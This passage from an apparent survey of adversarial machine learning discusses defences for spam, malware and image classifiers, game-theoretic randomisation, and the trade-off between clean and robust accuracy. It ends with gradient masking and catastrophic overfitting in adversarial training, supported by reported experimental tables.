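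The new filter was more accurate on attacked mail than naive Bayes was on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues relate this to the regularising effect that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in adversarial training, but the evidence for such an effect here is incomplete. The attack alters only spam, so the drop in false alarms is an improvement on clean data. However, the comparison does not measure how much undisguised spam the new filter would catch. The filter assigns such spam a low probability, so it may well miss more of it.

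The approach also works with more than two classes. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) tests it on sorting programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software, using 76 yes-or-no features. A standard classifier got 68% of unaltered programs right, but only 52% after an attacker changed at most one feature of each malicious program. A defence that assumed every program one change away was equally likely to be the original also got 52%. Modelling which change the attacker would prefer raised this to 66%. Both defences used the limit of one change, so the improvement came from modelling the attacker's aim. However, the test favoured the method because the defender's guesses about the attacker were correct on average.

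With many features, searching for every possible original takes too long. For neural networks, Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate the attacker during training and minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x') + \lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert + \left|\log p(x) - \log p(x')\right|$$

The first two terms are the losses on the clean input and its attacked copy. The third keeps their logits similar, as in logit pairing, and the last keeps the network from treating either one as a much more typical input than the other. Random step sizes, random numbers of steps and added noise represent uncertainty about the attacker. On handwritten digits, a small network trained this way resisted FGSM and PGD better than one with ordinary adversarial training.

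### Protecting only the errors that matter

The malware experiment has four program classes, so a classifier can mistake one class for another in 12 ways. The attacker benefits from only three of these errors: classifying a trojan, adware or a virus as harmless. Cost-sensitive robust training concentrates the penalty on errors like these.

For a linear classifier with a separate set of weights $w_k$ for each class, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can reduce the gap between the scores of the true class $y$ and another class $j$ by at most $\epsilon\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_*$. If $C_{yj}$ is the cost of mistaking class $y$ for class $j$, the defender can use the penalty

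$$H(x,y) = \sum_{j \ne y} C_{yj}\,\max\left(0,\; 1 - (w_y - w_j)\cdot x + \epsilon\lVert w_y - w_j\rVert_*\right)$$

For simplicity, this leaves out the constants in the scores. With a neural network, the defender can estimate the same harm by running PGD towards class $j$.

Setting nine of the 12 costs to zero removes the penalty on differences between the weights for trojans, adware and viruses. The classifier can then learn to tell these classes apart using features that an attacker could easily change, which an equal penalty on all errors would discourage. The penalty also excludes harmless programs mistaken for malware, so it moves the boundary towards harmless programs, just as the spam threshold moved from 2 towards 1.

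The narrower protection fails if the defender has misjudged the aim. For example, an attacker might want a trojan to pass as adware so that it gets a milder response, and the penalty would do nothing to prevent this.

### Why a rational attacker makes the defender randomise

An attacker who learns a fixed rule knows what will get past it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* models a game in which the defender can use any classifier and the attacker adapts to it. The attacker earns a reward $R(v)$ for an attack $v$ even if the defender detects it, but loses $c$ when detected.

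Fixed choices are usually unstable in this game. If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker looks for a rewarding attack that the classifier misses, and if the attacker always uses the same attack, the defender can flag exactly that one. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, both choose at random.

The defender draws a random threshold and flags any behaviour that would earn an attacker more than that amount. The thresholds follow a distribution that makes all the attacks in use equally profitable:

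$$R(v) - c\,\pi(v) = \text{constant}$$

where $\pi(v)$ is the probability of detection. Suppose detection costs the attacker 8, and two attacks earn 6 and 10. The defender must then detect the second attack 50 percentage points more often, for instance 70% of the time instead of 20%. The attacker responds by imitating normal behaviour, but only the kinds that would earn an attacker the most.

The attack rate also changes the defender's objective. If a share $p$ of users are attackers, the objective multiplies the loss from false alarms by $(1-p)/p$, so false alarms count for more when attackers are rare.

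The assumption that attackers keep their reward even when they are detected fits malicious apps that do some harm before a store removes them, but Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it does not fit spam filtering, where a blocked email earns nothing. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau (2021) allow any rewards for detected and undetected attacks, and let the defender be unsure which of several kinds of attacker is present.

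In their example, a card thief gains the amount $A$ if a payment goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. The bank's best probability of flagging a payment is

$$\pi(A) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{G}{A}\right)$$

where $G$ is the most that the thief can expect to gain. If $G$ is 70 euros, the bank never flags payments of up to 70 euros, but flags half of those for 140 euros and 90% of those for 700. Above 70 euros, the thief gains 70 on average whatever the amount.

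Roussillon and Loiseau calculated $G$ from 284,807 real card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The bank flagged about 90% of 700-euro payments when blocking an honest payment cost it 0.6% of the amount, and about 10% when it cost 7.4%. Honest 700-euro payments were flagged at the same rates, so the optimal defence against a rare attack can still block most honest payments of a given size if the bank puts a low cost on false alarms.

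Randomising helps less when the defender has only similar classifiers to choose from. *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) considers a defender with two classifiers that disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. An attacker who can choose a single input picks one that fools the classifier used more often. This input also fools the other classifier with probability $1-\Delta$. The best defence is to use each classifier half the time, but the attack still succeeds with probability $1-\Delta/2$. Two classifiers with error rates of 5% disagree on at most 10% of inputs, so the attack would succeed at least 95% of the time.

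Against indiscriminate attacks such as bulk spam, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually just use the more accurate classifier. In their model, these attacks depend little on which classifier the defender uses, so randomising between classifiers gains little. The case for randomising is therefore strongest against attackers who study a particular filter and adapt to it.

### When is defending worth its clean cost?

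A defence that reduces clean accuracy can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, calculated the break-even point for an image classifier from the CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues. Adversarial training had reduced its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. If an attacker alters a share $\rho$ of all inputs, the defended network is more accurate overall only if

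$$\rho > \frac{\text{clean accuracy lost}}{\text{clean accuracy lost} + \text{robust accuracy gained}}$$

In this case the break-even point is about 17% of all inputs. The 36% in the threshold example is a share of malicious items only, and corresponds to 18% of all items. If only 1% of emails are spam, spammers can alter at most 1% of all emails, even if they disguise every message they send.

The formula also gives the share of images that must be attacked before an increase in a penalty's weight improves overall accuracy. In the TRADES results on CIFAR-10, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 helps if the attacker alters more than 19% of images. Raising it from 1 to 3 helps only above 39%, and from 3 to 5 only above about 70%. A defender who expects few attacks is therefore better off with a low weight, even though higher weights give better robust accuracy.

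Samsinger and colleagues assume that an error does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. If errors on attacked inputs do ten times as much harm, the break-even point falls from 17% to about 2%, so a defence can be worthwhile even when attacks are rare.

The attack rate may also respond to the defence. In their game, a rational attacker attacks only if the chance of success is greater than

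$$\mu = \frac{\text{cost of an attack} + \text{penalty for failure}}{\text{reward for success} + \text{penalty for failure}}$$

When attacks take little effort and failure has few consequences, $\mu$ is close to zero and the attacker alters every input they control. Samsinger and colleagues suggest that the attacker may control as little as 1% of inputs. The undefended network can then be the better choice even though the attacker always attacks.

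The outcome can differ when attacks are expensive. Suppose an attack costs 6 and earns 10 if it succeeds, with no further penalty for failure, so $\mu$ is 60%. It succeeds 95% of the time against the undefended network and 50% of the time against the defended one. If the defender always used the defended network, the attacker would give up. The defender would then prefer the undefended network for its clean accuracy, and the attacks would resume. If the attacker controls enough inputs, then in equilibrium the defender uses the undefended network for a random 22% of inputs, which makes the average success rate 60%. The attacker alters just enough inputs to make the two networks equally accurate overall.

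## Why does clean accuracy fall, and by how much?

Clean accuracy falls mainly because some features that help on ordinary inputs are easy for an attacker to change, and a penalty makes the classifier rely on them less. On handwritten digits, the drop is often too small to measure. On CIFAR-10, training a small network against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8/255 typically lowers clean accuracy by about 11 or 12 percentage points. Researchers disagree about how much of the drop is unavoidable and how much comes from limited data and imperfect training.

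### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which high clean accuracy rules out robustness. Each input has the label +1 or −1. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

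Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 0.01, so on clean data its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, more often than the reliable feature does.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move every weak feature against the label. This shifts the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, and a classifier that uses this average gets 99.9% of inputs wrong. The same attack moves the reliable feature only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses this feature alone is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

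No classifier can have the best of both. If the reliable feature is right with probability $p < 1$ and the attacker's $\ell_\infty$ budget is at least $2\eta$, then any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is also 95%, which a classifier using only the reliable feature achieves.

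The bound holds because the classifier cannot tell some attacked inputs from clean inputs of the other class. When an attacked input has the label +1 and its reliable feature is right, its weak features follow the pattern of the other class, so it looks just like a clean input with the label −1 whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one of them right. Inputs of the first kind, with either label, make up 95% of attacked inputs, while those of the second kind make up only 5% of clean ones. Each point of clean accuracy given up can therefore add at most 19 points of robust accuracy. The newsletters in the pharmacy example create the same conflict.

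More data or a more flexible classifier would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself. A smaller attack budget would help. If the attacker can move each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, and it is more accurate than the reliable feature on both clean and attacked inputs.

The training method determines which rule a classifier learns. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$. Ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% but robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

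They also looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training ignored the weakest ones. Ordinary training on only the better-correlated pixels produced a robust classifier. Adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This directly supports the explanation, but only for linear models on an easy task.

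*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks with ordinary training and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, the $\ell_\infty$ change needed to fool a network is about two thirds smaller at 80% accuracy than at 60%. The paper suggests that telling similar classes apart, such as two breeds of dog, requires sensitivity to small differences, which also helps an attacker. The networks differed in design as well as accuracy, so the comparison cannot show that higher accuracy made them easier to fool.

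### Inputs close to the boundary

The conflict can be measured by splitting robust error into clean error and boundary error, which arises only under attack. In the example above, the weak features have a clean error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while the reliable feature has 5% and 0%.

This split is only a way of counting errors, so it does not imply that one kind must rise when the other falls. A classifier could reduce both by moving its boundary to a region with few inputs. The two goals conflict when every such move also puts some inputs on the wrong side.

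Zhang and colleagues measured how the two errors change with the penalty weight in TRADES. The figures below are for a ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, attacked using 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031.

| Penalty weight | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.4% | 51.9% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 12.1% | 46.4% | 41.5% |
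| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 50.6% |

The rows trace a trade-off curve between robust and clean accuracy. For each point of robust accuracy gained, the classifier loses about 0.16 points of clean accuracy between the first two rows and about 1.4 points between the last two.

Boundary error can be misleading on its own, because an input that the network misclassifies without an attack does not count as vulnerable. Between weights of 2 and 5, boundary error falls by 5.9 points, but 3.5 of those points reappear as clean errors.

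Clean accuracy falls much less on handwritten digits. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and a 40-step PGD attack, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased a small convolutional network's robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7%. Its clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point, from 99.4% to 99.2% after rounding. Zhang and colleagues think this is probably because the task is easier.

### Lower confidence

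In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) studied how adversarial training changes a network's confidence. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of three strengths. For each test image, they measured the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. As the training attack got stronger, the margins became more concentrated around zero, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell.

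They trace this to the weights of each layer, which usually amplify changes in some directions more than in others. If a layer multiplies a change in one direction by 3 and in another by 0.5, the attacker should aim for the first. Training against stronger attacks made these factors more even in most layers, which leaves the attacker fewer directions to exploit.

However, the differences between a cat and a dog pass through the same layers. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the network cannot distinguish these differences from the attacker's changes, so it smooths out both. Its predictions become less confident, and more test images end up slightly on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

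The experiments also show that a regulariser can narrow the gap between the training loss and the test loss but still reduce accuracy. A narrower gap normally indicates less overfitting, but a narrow gap shows only that the network does about equally well on both sets, which is also true of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

Crowding alone cannot explain the extra errors, since shrinking all the logits by the same factor changes no decisions. A correctly classified image becomes an error only when its margin changes sign, which can happen if training suppresses the features that kept it on the right side of the decision boundary. Wen and colleagues therefore describe how the network changes, but do not establish that a robust network has to lose accuracy.

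### Is the loss unavoidable?

The example of Tsipras and colleagues proves that some problems have an unavoidable trade-off. Whether image classification is one of them is still disputed.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the fall in clean accuracy is avoidable, because the classes are well separated. Suppose that any two images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. A change of at most $\epsilon$ then leaves each image closer to its original than to any image of another class. A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest original would therefore be right on all clean and attacked images. On this view, clean accuracy falls because training fails to find such a classifier.

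This argument requires separation between all the images that could occur, but a data set contains only a sample of them. In the example with 10,000 weak features, any two inputs almost certainly differ by more than 1 in at least one feature, so their $\ell_\infty$ distance is far greater than twice the attacker's budget of 0.06. Any sample of practical size is therefore well separated, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Separation within a data set shows only that a flexible enough network can fit those images robustly.

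Tsipras and colleagues question whether human vision shows that an image classifier can be both accurate and robust. They point out that humans are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore.

A lack of data can also create a trade-off that more data would remove. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training eliminates the trade-off in linear regression without noise. This method trains an ordinary model, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a robust model on the enlarged data set. The added labels keep the robust model close to the ordinary one on clean inputs. *Robust Alignment* has a related theorem for two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud in $d$ dimensions. In that setting, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled examples can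 close the gap between lower bounds on the clean and robust errors.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy more when they used more training data. With few examples, it improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. As they added examples, networks with ordinary training caught up with the adversarially trained ones and then overtook them.

This does not refute the limited-data explanation. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* describes earlier theoretical work on weak attackers in which the drop in clean accuracy grows with the amount of data at first, then shrinks to zero. Current image datasets could still be in the range where the drop grows.

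### When clean accuracy improves

Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM training reduced a maxout network's clean error on handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images. The larger network they trained afterwards had an even lower clean error.

Such gains are most likely when the network has too few examples to learn the task well and the attack makes changes that a good classifier should ignore anyway, because the attacked copies act as useful extra training data. Tsipras and colleagues saw less of this effect on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet, and suggest that ignoring small pixel changes may matter less for those tasks.

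Small perturbation budgets also help clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* cites AdvProp, which improved clean accuracy by using small perturbations and an adjusted form of normalisation inside the network. AdvProp was intended only to improve clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether the networks also became more robust.

When a defence appears not to lower clean accuracy, careful tuning may be part of the reason. Johnson and Rim report clean accuracies on handwritten digits of 99.48% for an undefended network, 99.53% with their penalty and 99.46% with 40-step PGD training at an $\ell_2$ budget of 7.5% of the image's norm. These differences amount to a handful of images, and they warn that accuracy on this data set may be too close to its maximum to reveal a trade-off. With simple, fixed settings, their penalty had lowered clean accuracy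 by one or two points. They recovered the loss by adjusting the penalty's strength during training and picking the best of 25 random starting points.

### The cost on harder images

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, show how the drop in clean accuracy grows with the perturbation budget. They used PGD to train a separate ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for each of several $\ell_\infty$ budgets, then tested every network with AutoAttack at every budget.

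| Budget in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 27.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Training a network to resist changes of one colour level (1/255) lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised accuracy under that attack from 28% to 84%. Training against changes of eight levels (8/255) lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Training against a stronger attack than necessary also reduces accuracy under weak ones. Under a one-level attack, the network trained for eight levels was nine points less accurate than the one trained for one level.

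The drop in clean accuracy depends more on the data set than on the size of the network. The next table compares ordinary training with PGD training at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The robust figures come from a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget. The three data sets have 10, 100 and 200 classes, and the WideResNet-28-10 is much larger than the ResNet-18.

| Data set | Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
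|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 84.1% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4% | 86.4% | 45.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 55.6% | 20.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4% | 60.2% | 23.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 51.5% | 36.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8% | 59.8% | 39.6% |

Clean accuracy fell most on CIFAR-100, by 18 to 20 points. It fell by only nine or ten points on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, so a larger number of classes does not by itself increase the loss. The larger network lost about two points less than the small one on both CIFAR datasets, but one point more on Tiny-ImageNet.

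Results for the same method can vary widely between studies, so comparisons within a single study are more reliable. For PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, *Robust Alignment* reports 82.9% clean accuracy and 46.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while Hou and Liu report 84.1% and 31.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that *Robust Alignment* gives results for the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD, since robust accuracy can decline late in training.

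### One network for several budgets

Hou and Liu then tried to avoid the trade-off by training a single network that takes the budget as an extra input. This input rescales and shifts the network's internal features, so it can behave more like an ordinary classifier at a budget of zero and more like a robust one at 8/255. They trained the network with budgets picked at random from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels.

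When a fifth of the training images were clean, a ResNet-18 of this kind reached 92.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The network trained only for 8/255 was about as robust, but its clean accuracy was eight points lower.

But the two figures come from different settings of the network. Hou and Liu set the budget to zero for the clean test and to 8/255 for the attack. In practice, a defender rarely knows which inputs an attacker has altered. Hou and Liu's main version, trained with more clean images, reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% accuracy under attack when the setting matched the test. Fixing the setting at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy to 87.4%, and fixing it at zero lowered accuracy under the 8/255 attack to 11.7%.

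Even 87.4% is three points better than the network trained only for 8/255. But under AutoAttack at 8/255, the adjustable network's accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 31.3% for the specialised one. So some of its apparent advantage depends on testing with a weaker attack.

Hou and Liu also varied the share of clean images in training. The robust accuracy figures below are again for 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with the budget setting matched to the test.

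| Share of clean images | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-28-10, clean | WideResNet-28-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.1% | 43.5% | 94.2% | 48.3% |
| 33% | 92.8% | 44.9% | 94.6% | 46.6% |
| 43% | 93.9% | 45.2% | 94.4% | 45.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 44.2% | 94.9% | 43.7% |

On the small network, raising the share from 20% to 43% improved clean and robust accuracy by almost two points each. On the larger one, raising it from 20% to 50% improved clean accuracy by 0.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 points. The effect of changing the training mix can therefore depend on the network. The table gives no ranges, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

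### Methods that report a better trade-off

Several recent training methods improve both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the older methods they improve on were losing some accuracy unnecessarily. The papers introducing these methods give different explanations for that loss.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how much a PGD attack changed the logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. The logits changed less on images where the attack succeeded, although earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the network had not learned these images well enough. Wang and Liu conclude that training forces the logits of clean and attacked copies too close together, and so discards information that could help place the decision boundary. Another explanation is that these images were already near the boundary, where a small change in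 the logits is enough to change the decision.

Their remedy, robust perception, lets the logits change as long as they change steadily. For an attacked image $x'$ and the point $\tilde{x}$ halfway between it and the clean image $x$, the added penalty is proportional to

$$\left\lVert \big(z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)\big) - \big(z(x') - z(\tilde{x})\big) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The penalty is zero when both halves of the attack change the logits by the same amount and in the same direction, whereas logit pairing penalises any change.

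*Robust Alignment*, by some of the same researchers, studies training images whose classification an attack can change with a tenth of the usual budget. Varying the strength of the attack on these images during training hardly affected the final robustness of a ResNet-18, but did affect its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on the most fragile images therefore seem to lower clean accuracy while adding little robustness. The paper's method weakens those attacks and adds a penalty that makes predictions change smoothly between two edited versions of the same image.

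*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) uses two larger networks as teachers for a small one. The small network learns to copy the answers of a teacher with ordinary training on clean images, and those of a robust teacher trained with TRADES on attacked images.

The next table shows the effect of adding each method to an existing one on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. ReBAT is a 2023 adversarial training method that averages a network's weights during training. PreActResNet-18 is a variant of ResNet-18, and WideResNet-34-10 is much larger.

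| Change | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust perception added to PGD training | ResNet-18 | 82.9%, 46.7% | 83.2%, 48.0% |
| *Robust Alignment* instead of PGD training | ResNet-18 | 82.9%, 46.7% | 83.7%, 47.9% |
| *Robust Alignment* added to ReBAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.1%, 50.7% | 82.8%, 51.7% |
| Clean teacher added to a robust teacher | PreActResNet-18 | 83.6%, 51.8% | 84.0%, 51.9% |
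| Robust perception added to ReBAT | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.3%, 54.8% | 86.8%, 55.0% |

Both accuracies rose in every row, so at least part of the usual loss is avoidable. But the largest gain in clean accuracy was 1.5 points, which leaves most of the gap to the about 95% that similar networks reach with ordinary training.

Some of the gains also depend on the training method they are added to. When Wang and Liu added robust perception to MART, which treats misclassified images differently during training, clean accuracy on a ResNet-18 fell from 77.9% to 75.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.3 points. On the ResNet-18, *Robust Alignment* exceeded the strongest competing method by 0.3 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points under AutoAttack, which is about the same as the variation between runs. Takahashi and colleagues' second teacher made training take about 1.5 times as long.

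By convention, such comparisons exclude extra training data. They are a fair test of training methods, but do not show how accurate a larger robust network can become when trained on more images.

### Comparing methods along the curve

A method that raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy may only have moved to another point on the same trade-off curve. Hou and Liu cite earlier work in which plain PGD training achieved trade-offs comparable to those of newer methods once its training budget was adjusted. A fair comparison varies the settings of both methods and measures which is more robust at the same clean accuracy.

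A sweep can also rule out some settings. Takahashi and colleagues varied the weight on attacked images in their two-teacher method, using the PreActResNet-18 and the attack from the table above. At a weight of 0.85, clean accuracy was 84.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.7%. At 0.95, the figures were 83.5% and 51.6%. On these results, there is no reason to choose the higher weight, because both accuracies are lower.

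Several of these researchers summarise the trade-off in one number, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$:

$$\frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

At a clean accuracy of 84% and a robust accuracy of 52%, one extra percentage point of robust accuracy raises the score from this formula as much as 2.6 extra points of clean accuracy. That weighting would suit a defender who expects an attacker to alter about 72% of inputs.

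The ranking can reverse when attacks are less frequent. In a comparison by Takahashi and colleagues, B-MTARD, an earlier method with two teachers, has 89.5% clean accuracy and 45.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own method has 84.0% and 51.9%, and a higher harmonic mean (64.2 against 60.0). But if all errors are equally serious, B-MTARD is the better choice unless the attacker alters more than 45% of the images, because it makes fewer errors overall.

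## How can a defence beat its own attack and still fail?

The measured trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful inputs. This limit can be far too high when the defender has trained against the same attack. Training can lower the loss on the attack's inputs by moving the decision boundary away from the data, but also by distorting the loss surface so that the attack misses harmful inputs. In the second case, the defence fails against an attacker who finds those inputs, even one who stays within the threat model.

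### Gradient masking

Gradient masking leaves harmful inputs within the budget, but the gradients no longer lead the attack to them. Suppose a defender multiplies all the logits of a trained network by 1,000. No decision changes, so the same inputs still fool the network. But if the correct class's logit was 1 above the next highest, it is now 1,000 above, and the computer rounds the class's probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide the logits by 1,000 before computing the gradient, and the attack works again.

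A bumpy loss can have the same effect. Suppose that as the attacker raises one feature, the loss reaches a small peak at 0.05, dips, and then climbs much higher as the change nears the budget of 0.3. PGD with steps of 0.01 gets stuck at the small peak. A step of 0.2 would jump over the dip, and a different starting point might avoid the dip altogether.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) studied two penalties that Kannan and colleagues had tried without attacked images. Clean logit pairing pushes the logits of random clean images to match, and logit squeezing keeps all logits small. They found that networks trained with these penalties had bumpy losses. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3.

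| Training | No attack | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | PGD, 200 steps of 0.2 | The same from 10,000 random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 98.8% | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The stronger attack removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the two penalties, but only seven points of the robustness from PGD training. Restarts mattered because, for some images, very few starting points led to a mistake. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single run will almost certainly miss the mistake, 1,000 runs will find it 63% of the time, and 10,000 will almost always find it.

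### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM can destroy a network's robustness to PGD within one epoch. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy on test images under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A defender who tested only with FGSM would have concluded that the network's robustness had doubled.

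FGSM finds the worst change within the budget if the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed region. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the network came to this with

$$\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the clean image then gave almost no information about the loss elsewhere in the allowed region.

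The collapse happened even in a network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. But in deep networks, the researchers could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

Small changes to FGSM training can prevent the collapse or bring it back. Wong and colleagues tested several versions on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, against PGD with 50 steps and ten random starts.

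| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image, step of 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

To know when to stop training, they ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch. A sudden drop in accuracy on that batch is enough to reveal the collapse.

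Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments suggest that random starts help by reducing the size of the change to the image, rather than by making the training attacks more varied, as Wong and colleagues suggested. A random start followed by a projection back into the budget moves the image less on average than a full FGSM step. Shortening the step to 7/255, without randomness, gave almost the same accuracy under PGD as a random start (45.4% against 45.6%).

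Even with a random start, the network ended up with no accuracy under PGD at a budget of 10/255. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports that training with random starts collapsed after about 70 epochs, so a short run can miss the problem. The collapse also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it for another one-step attack and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw it with two-step PGD at larger budgets.

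They prevented it by adding a penalty on one minus the alignment, which made training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. But FGSM training can also give real protection. Wong and colleagues used exact verification, which checks every allowed change, on a small digit classifier trained with FGSM from random starts, and proved that 96.8% of test images were safe from $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.1. The estimate from PGD was 97.5%, so in this case the attack gave a result close to the proven one.

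### What SORA adds

Teymourian and colleagues, who developed SORA, tested a collapsed network on FGSM steps of different sizes. The network had trained with steps of 8/255. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, so an attacker could do more damage by changing the image less. They call this epsilon overfitting.

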